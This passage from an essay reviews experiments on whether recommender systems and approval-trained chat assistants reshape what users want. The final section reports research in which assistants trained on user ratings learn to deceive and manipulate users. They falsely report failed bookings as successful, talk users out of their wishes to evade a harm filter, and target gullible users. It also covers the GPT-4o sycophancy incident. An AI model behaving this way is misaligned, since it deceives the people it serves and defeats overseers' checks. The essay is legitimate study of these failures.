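| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

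Three of the four columns are similar, and the exception is the first, which shows people who were already using the chronological feed and stayed on it. Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed seem to have brought newcomers roughly level with established users, and seven weeks off it seem to have undone none of its effect. But people were randomly assigned only within each pair of columns. Those in the first two had chosen the chronological feed, while those in the last two mostly had the default.

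Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more often. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often, and posts from news organizations 58% less often.

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. To see how much this mattered, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Chronological feeds make a useful test because they apply the same simple rule to everyone. They contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. The accounts that switchers followed would therefore have kept shaping what they read even without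 the algorithm. The sample was small, however, since only 599 people recorded their feeds at the end.

Gauthier and colleagues infer that people who turn off the algorithm keep following the accounts they discovered through it, which would explain why turning it off had no effect. But nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The inference relies on long-standing users of the algorithm, who followed much the same kinds of accounts whether or not they turned it off.

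The evidence that switching the algorithm on changed opinions is also weaker than the evidence that switching it off had no effect. About 1,200 people began with the chronological feed, and about 3,800 began with the algorithm. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the opinion index runs from 0.04 to 0.21. If the true effect were only 0.06, an experiment this imprecise would usually fail to produce a statistically significant result, and any significant estimates would tend to be too high.

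People who choose a chronological feed may also be more easily influenced by an algorithm, or more sensitive to some kinds of post. Those in the study were slightly older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

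Many of these people could also have used the algorithmic feed before they opted out, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. If the algorithm had always pushed opinions in the same direction and its effects were permanent, some of these users should already have changed, which would have left a smaller effect for the experiment to find. The algorithm could also have changed after Elon Musk acquired the company, more than six months before the experiment.

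The experiment's relevance depends on which of its measures count as preferences. A person's ranking of policy problems is fairly close to a preference, because it reflects what they want the government to work on. People who switched to the algorithm gave higher priority to problems that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, which is evidence for the third link. Opinions about Zelensky or the investigations into Trump also depend on what people believe has happened. People who followed a new account may only have discovered it, without any change in what they like. The effects on opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, some of whom may have found activists they would have liked all along.

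The rise in engagement doesn't establish the fourth link, that people's preferences shift towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Engagement and conservative opinions both increased while people were using the algorithm, but a feed full of popular posts could have raised engagement by itself. To establish the link, a study would have to show that people whose opinions had changed were easier to engage than similar people with the same feed whose opinions hadn't. There is also no evidence that X promoted conservative posts because it gained from making people more conservative. The posts may have attracted more clicks, which is reallyeli's simpler explanation, or the company may have favoured them for other reasons.

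### What happens when a recommender disappears

Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from a study that Andrew Guess and others conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, and the political content in their feeds changed considerably, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

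Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms don't change political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta result matches half of theirs. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X didn't change opinions either. The two studies don't contradict each other, though Facebook's feed during an election may have affected people differently from X's feed three years later.

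An experiment that removes a recommender can show whether tastes or opinions persist without it. It can't show where they came from. Several accounts make the same prediction about removal:

| If this is true | Adding a recommender should cause | Removing it should cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes are fixed | No change | No change |
| The recommender changes tastes, and the change lasts | A change | No change |
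| The recommender changes tastes, but the change fades | A change | A reversal |
| The recommender changes whom people follow, and those accounts sustain their opinions | A change | No change |

Removal can therefore provide evidence against the third account, at least over the length of the study, but it can't distinguish among the other three. The null result at Meta is consistent with fixed opinions and also with opinions that Facebook had durably changed years earlier. The results on X count against fixed opinions, if the people who opted for a chronological feed aren't too unusual. But they don't show whether the lasting change was in people's minds or in their lists of followed accounts. Unfollowing an account takes effort, so a list can stay the same even if the person has lost interest.

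Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely give weak evidence about whether posts from followed accounts sustain people's opinions. If they do, deactivation should have more effect than changing the feed, because it removes those posts as well as the algorithm. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and others paid people to deactivate Facebook and found that political polarization fell. But deactivation also removes friends' posts, arguments and everything else on Facebook, so the cause is hard to identify. A later study of deactivation during the 2020 election found lower support for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

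More targeted changes can affect how people feel within a short time. A 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and others used a browser extension to reorder people's algorithmic feeds on X. Moving posts hostile to the other party up or down affected users' own hostility towards that party. One expert told the Science Media Centre Spain that changing a feed's ideological balance often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also cautioned that the experiment took place at the height of the 2024 election and measured only short-term effects. The experiment demonstrates a power to steer people, much like the performative power that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define. But because researchers decided which posts to move, it can't show that a recommender would learn to use that power.

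### Random posts for two million people

The largest removal experiment took place in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a short-video and image platform that she calls TipTop, which has about 200 million users. Starting in February 2023, the platform replaced personalized recommendations with randomly chosen ones for about 2 million people, while about 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were taking part. The experiment therefore didn't rely on volunteers, who may differ from other users or behave differently when watched.

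The platform's algorithm describes each user with a list of numbers that represent the user's affinity for various kinds of post. For people in the random group, the platform replaced this list with a random one close to the average for all users, so their feeds resembled an average user's.

Kalra focuses on "toxic" posts, which she identifies with software from Google that estimates how likely a text is to drive people out of a discussion. Many of the political posts in this category attack India's Muslim minority. Her main results cover 231,814 active Hindi-language users during the first month. Compared with the control group, people with random feeds:

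- spent 35% less time on the platform, a fall of about two and a half hours from nearly seven
- viewed 14% fewer posts, and 27% fewer toxic posts
- shared 20% fewer toxic posts
- shared 18% more toxic posts for each one they viewed

The last figure is higher than the two before it imply. If toxic views fall by 27% and toxic shares by 20%, shares per view rise by only about 10%. Kalra's figure is presumably an average of each person's ratio, so people who see few toxic posts count as much as people who see many.

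She interprets the increase as people seeking out what they already like. People with random feeds did search more, but this can't explain much of the increase, since searches accounted for only 0.004% of shared posts. People may also have wanted a certain number of posts to pass on, as the platform's users often forward its content to WhatsApp groups. Someone who likes to send a couple of inflammatory posts a week could share a higher proportion of the ones they see when they see fewer, without any change in taste.

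People responded very differently depending on what they had viewed before the experiment. In the fifth with the most toxic feeds, control users saw 38 toxic posts in the month. Users with random recommendations saw 49% fewer, viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, and shared 34% fewer toxic ones. In the fifth with the least toxic feeds, control users saw 10 toxic posts. Those with random recommendations saw about 3 more but didn't share more, so a month of additional exposure apparently didn't increase their interest in such posts.

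This last result is a small test of added exposure within a removal experiment, and it is evidence against the idea that people are easily persuaded. But three extra posts a month is very little exposure, and nobody selected those posts to suit the person who saw them.

### An elasticity of 0.16

To separate the influence of the feed from that of people's own tastes, Kalra builds a mathematical model of sharing. Let q be the proportion of a person's feed that is toxic, p their own taste for toxic content, and s the proportion of toxic posts among those they share. In her model,

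s = q^θ × p^(1−θ).

The exponent θ measures the feed's influence on a scale from 0, where people share according to their own tastes whatever they see, to 1, where their sharing depends only on the feed. Kalra explains this influence as learning about social norms, since people may infer from their feeds what others like them find acceptable to share.

In this formula, θ is also the elasticity of sharing with respect to exposure, meaning the percentage change in s for each 1% change in q. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If the toxic proportion of someone's feed halved, the toxic proportion of what they share would therefore fall by only about 10% (0.5^0.16 ≈ 0.9).

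The average difference between the random group and the control group is not enough to produce this estimate, because everyone in the random group sees roughly the same mixture. Kalra instead compares people within that group who started in different places. Write q̄ for the toxic proportion of an average feed. If someone's sharing matched their taste p before the experiment, the formula predicts that its logarithm will change by

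θ × (log q̄ − log p).

People with a strong taste for toxic posts should therefore reduce their sharing most, and Kalra estimates θ from how steeply the reduction rises with that taste. She subtracts the change in the control group over the same period to allow for other causes. Her first estimate is 0.10, which rises to 0.16 after she corrects for error in measuring a person's usual feed from a limited number of viewed posts.

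Two of Kalra's assumptions matter here. She assumes that each person's taste, p, is fixed throughout, and that the algorithm had already matched their feed to it before the experiment, so that q equalled p. She can then use past behaviour as a measure of preference.

Suppose a user joined with little interest in anti-Muslim posts, and the recommender cultivated that interest over the following months. By December 2022, when Kalra took her baseline measurements, this user would be viewing and sharing many of these posts. The model would treat that behaviour as the user's own fixed taste. If the taste persisted when the recommendations became random, θ would be low, and Kalra would correctly conclude that a month of different content hardly affects sharing. But θ could be low even if the recommender had created the taste. The average user in her sample had opened an account in 2022, so the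 recommender had time to influence most of them before she began measuring.

The model also excludes beneficiary tampering for a second reason. In it, the number of posts a person views depends on how closely the feed matches their taste:

N = N_max − c × (log(q/p))²,

where c is a positive constant (the notation here condenses Kalra's). When q equals p, the person views N_max posts, whatever p is. A user who loves toxic posts and a user who hates them are equally valuable to the platform once it has matched their feeds. Even if the algorithm could change p, it would gain nothing by doing so. Russell's claim, and Carroll and colleagues' simulation with its attractor points, require some tastes to be more profitable than others. These are reasonable simplifications for Kalra's purpose, which is to predict how policies such as partly random feeds would affect toxic sharing. They mean that her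 estimate can't serve as evidence about the fourth or fifth link.

Her survey of more than 8,000 users bears more directly on the third link. It found no difference in political attitudes between the random and control groups after the intervention, and Kalra says it could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. Some of the changes on X were about that size, so a similar effect could have gone undetected. People who had viewed the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms during the experiment. If they found similar posts there, their total exposure fell by less than their exposure on TipTop did, and any attitudes the platform had helped to create would have had less chance to fade.

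The 35% fall in time spent supports part of Freitas-Groff's argument, since it shows that serving people's existing tastes is very valuable to a platform. It is still unknown how much a platform could gain by changing those tastes, because the platform may have created some of them itself.

### What people learn from recommendations and advertisements

David Holtz and others reported in 2020 on a podcast experiment at Spotify. Some users got recommendations personalized from their music listening, while others got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalization increased podcast listening by about 29% and made each person's choices about 12% less varied. It also affected what people played from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed.

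That last finding suggests that the recommendations influenced people's later choices. It could reflect a new preference, but people also return to a good podcast once they know about it, even if their tastes haven't changed. On the fourth link, listening increased and became narrower at the same time, but better-matched podcasts could have caused both. Spotify's records also show that people with varied tastes in music are more likely to stay, so narrower listeners are not necessarily more profitable.

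Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang came closer to isolating a lasting change in people. Their 2015 study at Google examined whether poor ads teach users to ignore later ones, which they called ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test can't answer this because the two groups are seeing different ads when their clicks are compared. So the researchers also compared the groups while both were seeing the same ads.

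One method was to show two groups different ads for some weeks and then show both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people had learned. Another method compared people who saw the experimental ads throughout with a group whose members changed every day and had mostly seen ordinary ads before. Both groups saw the experimental ads on the day they were compared, so researchers could measure the effect of the ads people had seen earlier without ending the experiment.

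People became more willing to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good web pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. Because Google had measured this lasting effect, it gave quality more weight in its ad auctions and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. In this case the effect favoured better treatment of users, since fewer and better ads preserved their willingness to click.

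The company chose a policy partly for its effect on how people would respond later. This resembles the fifth link, but with expectations in place of preferences, so it isn't evidence of a preference shift. It also shows that a large platform can measure such effects on its own users when it has a reason to.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment follows people from their first contact with a recommender, compares a system that gains from changing them with one that doesn't, and then measures whether they have become easier to satisfy. Establishing the last three links would require all three steps, but most of the techniques already exist.

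Such an experiment would recruit people new to a service, so that the recommender couldn't already have shaped their tastes for its content. It would assign them at random to three groups for perhaps six months. The first would get a recommender trained to increase engagement over several months. The second would get the same recommender trained only on the immediate response to each item. The third would get random recommendations, the baseline Carroll and colleagues propose for measuring preference shifts.

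Everyone would then move to the same feed. The researchers would clear the lists of followed accounts and delete the data each recommender had collected, since otherwise people's feeds would still differ. Before measuring preferences, they would give everyone the same broad sample of items to try, so that nobody lacked a preference only because they had never encountered the item. They would then ask people to choose among described options, with something real at stake, and repeat this several weeks later outside the app. A difference that remained would be hard to attribute to discovery or habit, and would support the third link.

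To test the fourth link, the researchers would train a new recommender from scratch for each group, using equal amounts of new data, and compare their scores. If people in the first group had become easier to satisfy, their recommender should score higher than the random group's. The score should be the one the original system was trained to raise, because a change that increases clicks might reduce retention or reported satisfaction. The researchers would also have to include people who had quit, because otherwise the loss of hard-to-please users could be mistaken for a change in taste.

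The comparison between the first and second groups bears on the fifth link. Both recommenders would have the same content and design, but only the first could gain from shaping users' future tastes. Larger preference shifts in the first group would be suggestive, but a long horizon also discourages clickbait, and that could change people in other ways. The researchers would therefore also need to test, as the forum thread suggested, whether the first recommender, but not the second, regularly gives up clicks now to move people towards tastes that produce more clicks later.

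Smaller effects take more people to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, the change in opinion on X. A difference of 0.02, which could still matter across a large platform, would require about 39,000 per group. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many, but Kalra's analysis included 63,041 people with random feeds.

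Ethics may be a greater obstacle than scale. The first group's recommender would be free to find profitable ways of changing people, and the experiment would be most informative if the recommender did change them. Informed consent and a low-stakes subject such as music or recipes would reduce the risk, but would make the results less relevant to politics or health. Telling people that a system may try to change their tastes could also put them on guard.

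Less ambitious versions would still be useful. An academic team could repeat the X experiment and, after seven weeks, have half of the people who switched the algorithm on turn it off and return to their original list of followed accounts. If their new opinions faded, the accounts they had added were probably sustaining them, whereas lasting opinions would mean the people themselves had changed.

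Kalra may already have data for another version of this test. TipTop's random recommendations ended in December 2023, and her records continue until March 2024. If the platform then restored personalized feeds, people who had received random recommendations for eleven months went back to the algorithm, while others had used it throughout. This would show the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been randomly assigned to go without it. The X experiment couldn't show this because its participants had chosen their original feeds.

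## Satisfaction and regret: whether users end up better served

Until someone runs the missing experiment, we can check the fourth link more easily by looking at satisfaction. If a recommender has made its users' wants easier to satisfy, users should be more satisfied with what they get, not just use it more. Researchers have asked people what they think of their feeds and offered them money to find out what the apps are worth to them.

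### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them in February 2023, and the other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

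Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform.

The algorithm's choices were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. The researchers had expected these choices to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back. Readers reported a little more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

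If the algorithm had shifted these regular users' wants toward what it served, they should have liked its political tweets more than they did. But the study measured their preferences at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they used to like such tweets even less. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because it helps people find some of the accounts they follow.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Still, people seem to want some one-sided political content even on reflection.

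Two newer studies had people try feeds built around what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants considered their own feeds more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The researchers had chosen people whose clicks and stated wishes conflicted, so the result can't show how common such people are. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and 23% had no preference. A more structured, manual way of stating their wishes made no significant difference.

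### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how use and satisfaction can diverge even if the company means well. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

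Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and takes the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts
- W, what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere
- q, the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested
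- p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without thinking

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then it has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes W. So

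expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Never hooks the user (p = 0, q = 0.9) | 10 | 5 |
| Hooks the user half the time (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 11 | 4 |
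| Very moreish (p = 0.8, q = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (p = 5/6, q = 0.9) | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish (p = 0.9, q = 0.9) | 0, since the user stays away | 0 |
| Never hooks the user, but interests them for longer (p = 0, q = 13/14) | 14 | 7 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens sessions by 40% but cuts the user's benefit by four-fifths. Content that holds the user's real interest for longer produces the same session length, but raises the benefit to 7. A company that records only session length can't tell these two changes apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can vary only p, the value that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If p goes any higher, the user quits.

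Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because it may also be better content. If the content's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the net benefit peaks at 6 when p is 0.5. It then declines, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions are at their longest.

### Hours people would rather not spend

In this model, a moreish video does not change what the user wants tomorrow. With addictive products, past use also raises later demand. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both this habit effect and poor self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

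To test for habit, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control, they gave some randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. This is the experiment on binding limits that *Recommended Selves* cites. Access to the tool reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access.

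Allcott and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (2026), their policy brief on the same experiment, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

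Reducing use improved wellbeing only a little. The payments raised a survey index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Paying people to leave Facebook altogether in 2018 also raised wellbeing by 0.09, and a more recent study of Facebook and Instagram found a gain of about 0.05.

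Habit formation looks rather like a preference shift. As the 2026 brief points out, this need not harm anyone, because people may be learning to get more out of the app. But if the apps had made people easier to satisfy, we would expect them to be content with the time they spent. Instead, habit had led many participants to use their phones more than they wanted. About 40% wanted to reduce their use by more than a fifth, and both the payments and the limits brought use closer to what people considered ideal.

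Another 42% wanted no change. The survey doesn't show whether they had always been content or had come to accept hours that would once have bothered them. The experiment also doesn't isolate recommendations from the other attractions of a phone, such as messages from friends, and it predates much of the growth of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching.

### Paying for everyone to leave

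Economists often value a free app by finding out how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. By this method, a large social media platform is worth at least $50 billion a year to its American users, well above the $20 billion that Allcott and colleagues estimate people lose through overuse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024) argue that the method can mislead because it values the app on the assumption that everyone else keeps it.

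Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to make choices, with real money at stake, about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some choices concerned a mass deactivation, which the researchers promised to carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a participant's university. The table gives averages for people who used the platform.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
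|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participating students are quitting too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay to have everyone quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would be better off if the platform didn't exist | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user values having TikTok along with everyone else at $24 less than a world without it. Quitting alone would cost this person a further $55, so staying is the sensible choice, even for someone with perfect self-control who wishes TikTok would disappear. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users with that wish why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

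Students who took the same survey about map apps wanted to keep them, which suggests that the answers about Instagram didn't just reflect a general dislike of technology companies. Doubt that the mass deactivation would happen doesn't seem to explain the answers either, since participants in the Instagram survey put its chance at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn et al., 2026) reports that the amount students would pay to remove TikTok from their campus rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

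The students were valuing whole platforms, so these figures don't measure the effect of recommendations. They do show that a company can increase use by making life worse for people who leave, without making its product better or its users less demanding.

### A bad measure or a changed want

A system exploits a bad measure when it raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to represent, as OneRec did with predicted viewing. The host who refills the chips makes a similar mistake, but the guest's tastes stay the same. They would have changed if the host had somehow made the guest stop wanting anything healthier.

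Researchers can't distinguish these cases from good service by clicks alone, but they can by measuring satisfaction against both the person's present and original wants.

| | Clicks | Satisfaction by present wants | Satisfaction by original wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | Rise | Rises | Rises |
| Exploiting clicks as a measure | Rise | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| Beneficiary tampering | Rise | Rises | Flat or falls |

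Twitter's political tweets fit the second row, as does Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the user's preferences stay fixed. Someone who opens an app out of habit and regrets it is easier to engage without being any easier to satisfy.

The two problems also need different remedies. Training a recommender on what people say they value reduces its reward for showing posts that people find hard to resist but regret. But, as in Alice's case, scoring it on satisfaction may also create a new incentive to change what people want.

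### When the system shapes the answer

A survey is a weak check if the system can influence the answers, as happened when displayed predictions influenced viewers' ratings of television programmes. A more thorough influence would be harder to detect. If Alice's worries about her diet had been soothed away, she would sincerely say in a survey that she was satisfied.

The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, which treats recommenders as an existing example of the problem, therefore uses a different standard, which is whether people can direct and correct the change in their own values. By this standard, Alice's satisfaction wouldn't excuse the assistant if it had made reconsidering harder for her.

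This objection weakens reports of satisfaction more than reports of regret. If the platforms had shaped people's answers in their own favour, we would expect people to sound content, and many don't, though they might have complained even more without that influence. Years of news stories about phone addiction may also have biased answers the other way, by teaching people they ought to feel guilty.

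Someone who only wants to sound responsible has less reason to pay for a screen-time limit, so paid choices reduce that worry. But they don't solve the problem of altered wants, because people spend money according to their current preferences, including any that a recommender gave them.

### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a recommender

Companies could defend their recommenders by saying that the systems find out what people want and supply it, which makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this defence has no coherent foundation. The defence judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences, so it needs an account of how choices reveal preferences and of which preferences matter for welfare. They argue that most research on recommenders has no such account and relies loosely on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy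 have since discredited. They therefore doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter.

In one of the studies of satisfaction, Twitter users engaged with political tweets that they didn't want, so their behaviour was a poor guide to their preferences. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study made considered choices to keep TikTok, but those choices didn't show that its existence made them better off. A recommender that can change preferences raises a further problem, because a company could change what people want and then cite the new wants in its own defence.

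Designers should stop treating clicks as proof that users are better off and seek better evidence of what benefits them. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (2025) proposes making welfare the explicit goal and using accurate predictions as a means to it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives a practical rule. When a recommendation may not leave the user better off, the system should either make none and let the user choose, or suggest something with less risk of a bad experience. This rule doesn't require a complete theory of welfare, but the system must be able to detect when its evidence is weak.

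Giving up on preferences as a standard may not help. *Preferences versus opportunities* argues that judging policies by the opportunities they give people, as some economists would rather do, is no more reliable or informative.

Judging whether users end up better served still requires deciding which of their preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the preferences people hold on reflection. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize the common practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Their criticism partly applies here, because a person who spends an hour on silly videos is not necessarily a careful planner whose impulses got in the way. It applies less to the experiment with screen-time limits, because participants decided for themselves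 how much was too much and kept to that limit for weeks.

Better measurement is a fairly good answer to the charge that recommenders use poor evidence, and Khosrowi and Beck themselves call for research to supply better foundations. But it doesn't justify satisfying wants that the recommender created, because that depends on which version of a person should count, which measurement can't settle.

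### Are people easier to satisfy?

The available evidence mostly doesn't show a rise in satisfaction, and a rise alone wouldn't establish the fourth link, since the content might simply have improved. Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher, and switching on X's algorithm increased engagement but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. This pattern fits algorithms that exploit people's existing impulses and social pressures better than it fits algorithms that lower people's standards in general.

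The link could still hold for some people. An average can hide a minority whose wants have adapted to their feeds, and none of these studies measured how much the same people liked the same items before and after months of exposure. Engineers have also trained most of these systems to increase use. A recommender scored on clicks gets the same score for the same number of clicks, whether the user is regretful or contented, so widespread regret is weak evidence about how a system scored on contentment would behave.

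## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Chat assistants come closer than recommenders to being scored on contentment. Companies train them partly on ratings from paid annotators who compare answers or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies first train a separate program, called a reward or preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write answers that this program scores highly.

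A recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas an assistant can write any text, so it can reassure people, argue with them or leave out a drawback. People also rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what they believe, feel or want, but they usually click on a video before it has affected them. A short horizon therefore protects people less than it does with clicks, as is also true of scoring by the final self.

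### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what an assistant learns from users' ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated version.

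| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do | Did the rating depend on changing the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage the urge | No, the user already had it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Yes, the user's beliefs or wish to travel |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks | Yes, the user's decision |
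| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | No |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant pandered to wishes and opinions users already had. The advice setting has the same structure as the indirect route in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, since the assistant's message affects what the user does, which then affects later ratings. But the researchers wrote the rule that going ahead leads to a good experience, and they acknowledge that this rule is unrealistic.

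The booking setting comes closest to beneficiary tampering. When the booking tool failed and the assistant couldn't supply a ticket, one of its tactics was to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gives up on the trip is easier to satisfy than one who still wants a ticket. The experiment shows that training can produce this tactic, but because the simulated users had no measurable preferences, it doesn't show that the tactic would change a real person's wishes.

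Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A model trained on its users' ratings can learn what works on each kind of user. With paid annotators, the model usually has no information about who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

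The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the assistant's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie users would soon have discovered. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to detect as manipulation.

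When Williams and colleagues had an assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

The models were small, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and no real users took part. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. That training did affect real people, but it changed what they believed rather than what they wanted.

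### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, copy on OpenAI's community forum).

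The fuller post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training that combined several reward signals, including correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Training on approval was therefore probably a partial cause, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates its effect from those of the other changes.

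User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company gave their response more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. The company was choosing among finished versions based on user approval, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, and this can favour a flattering model whatever caused the flattery.

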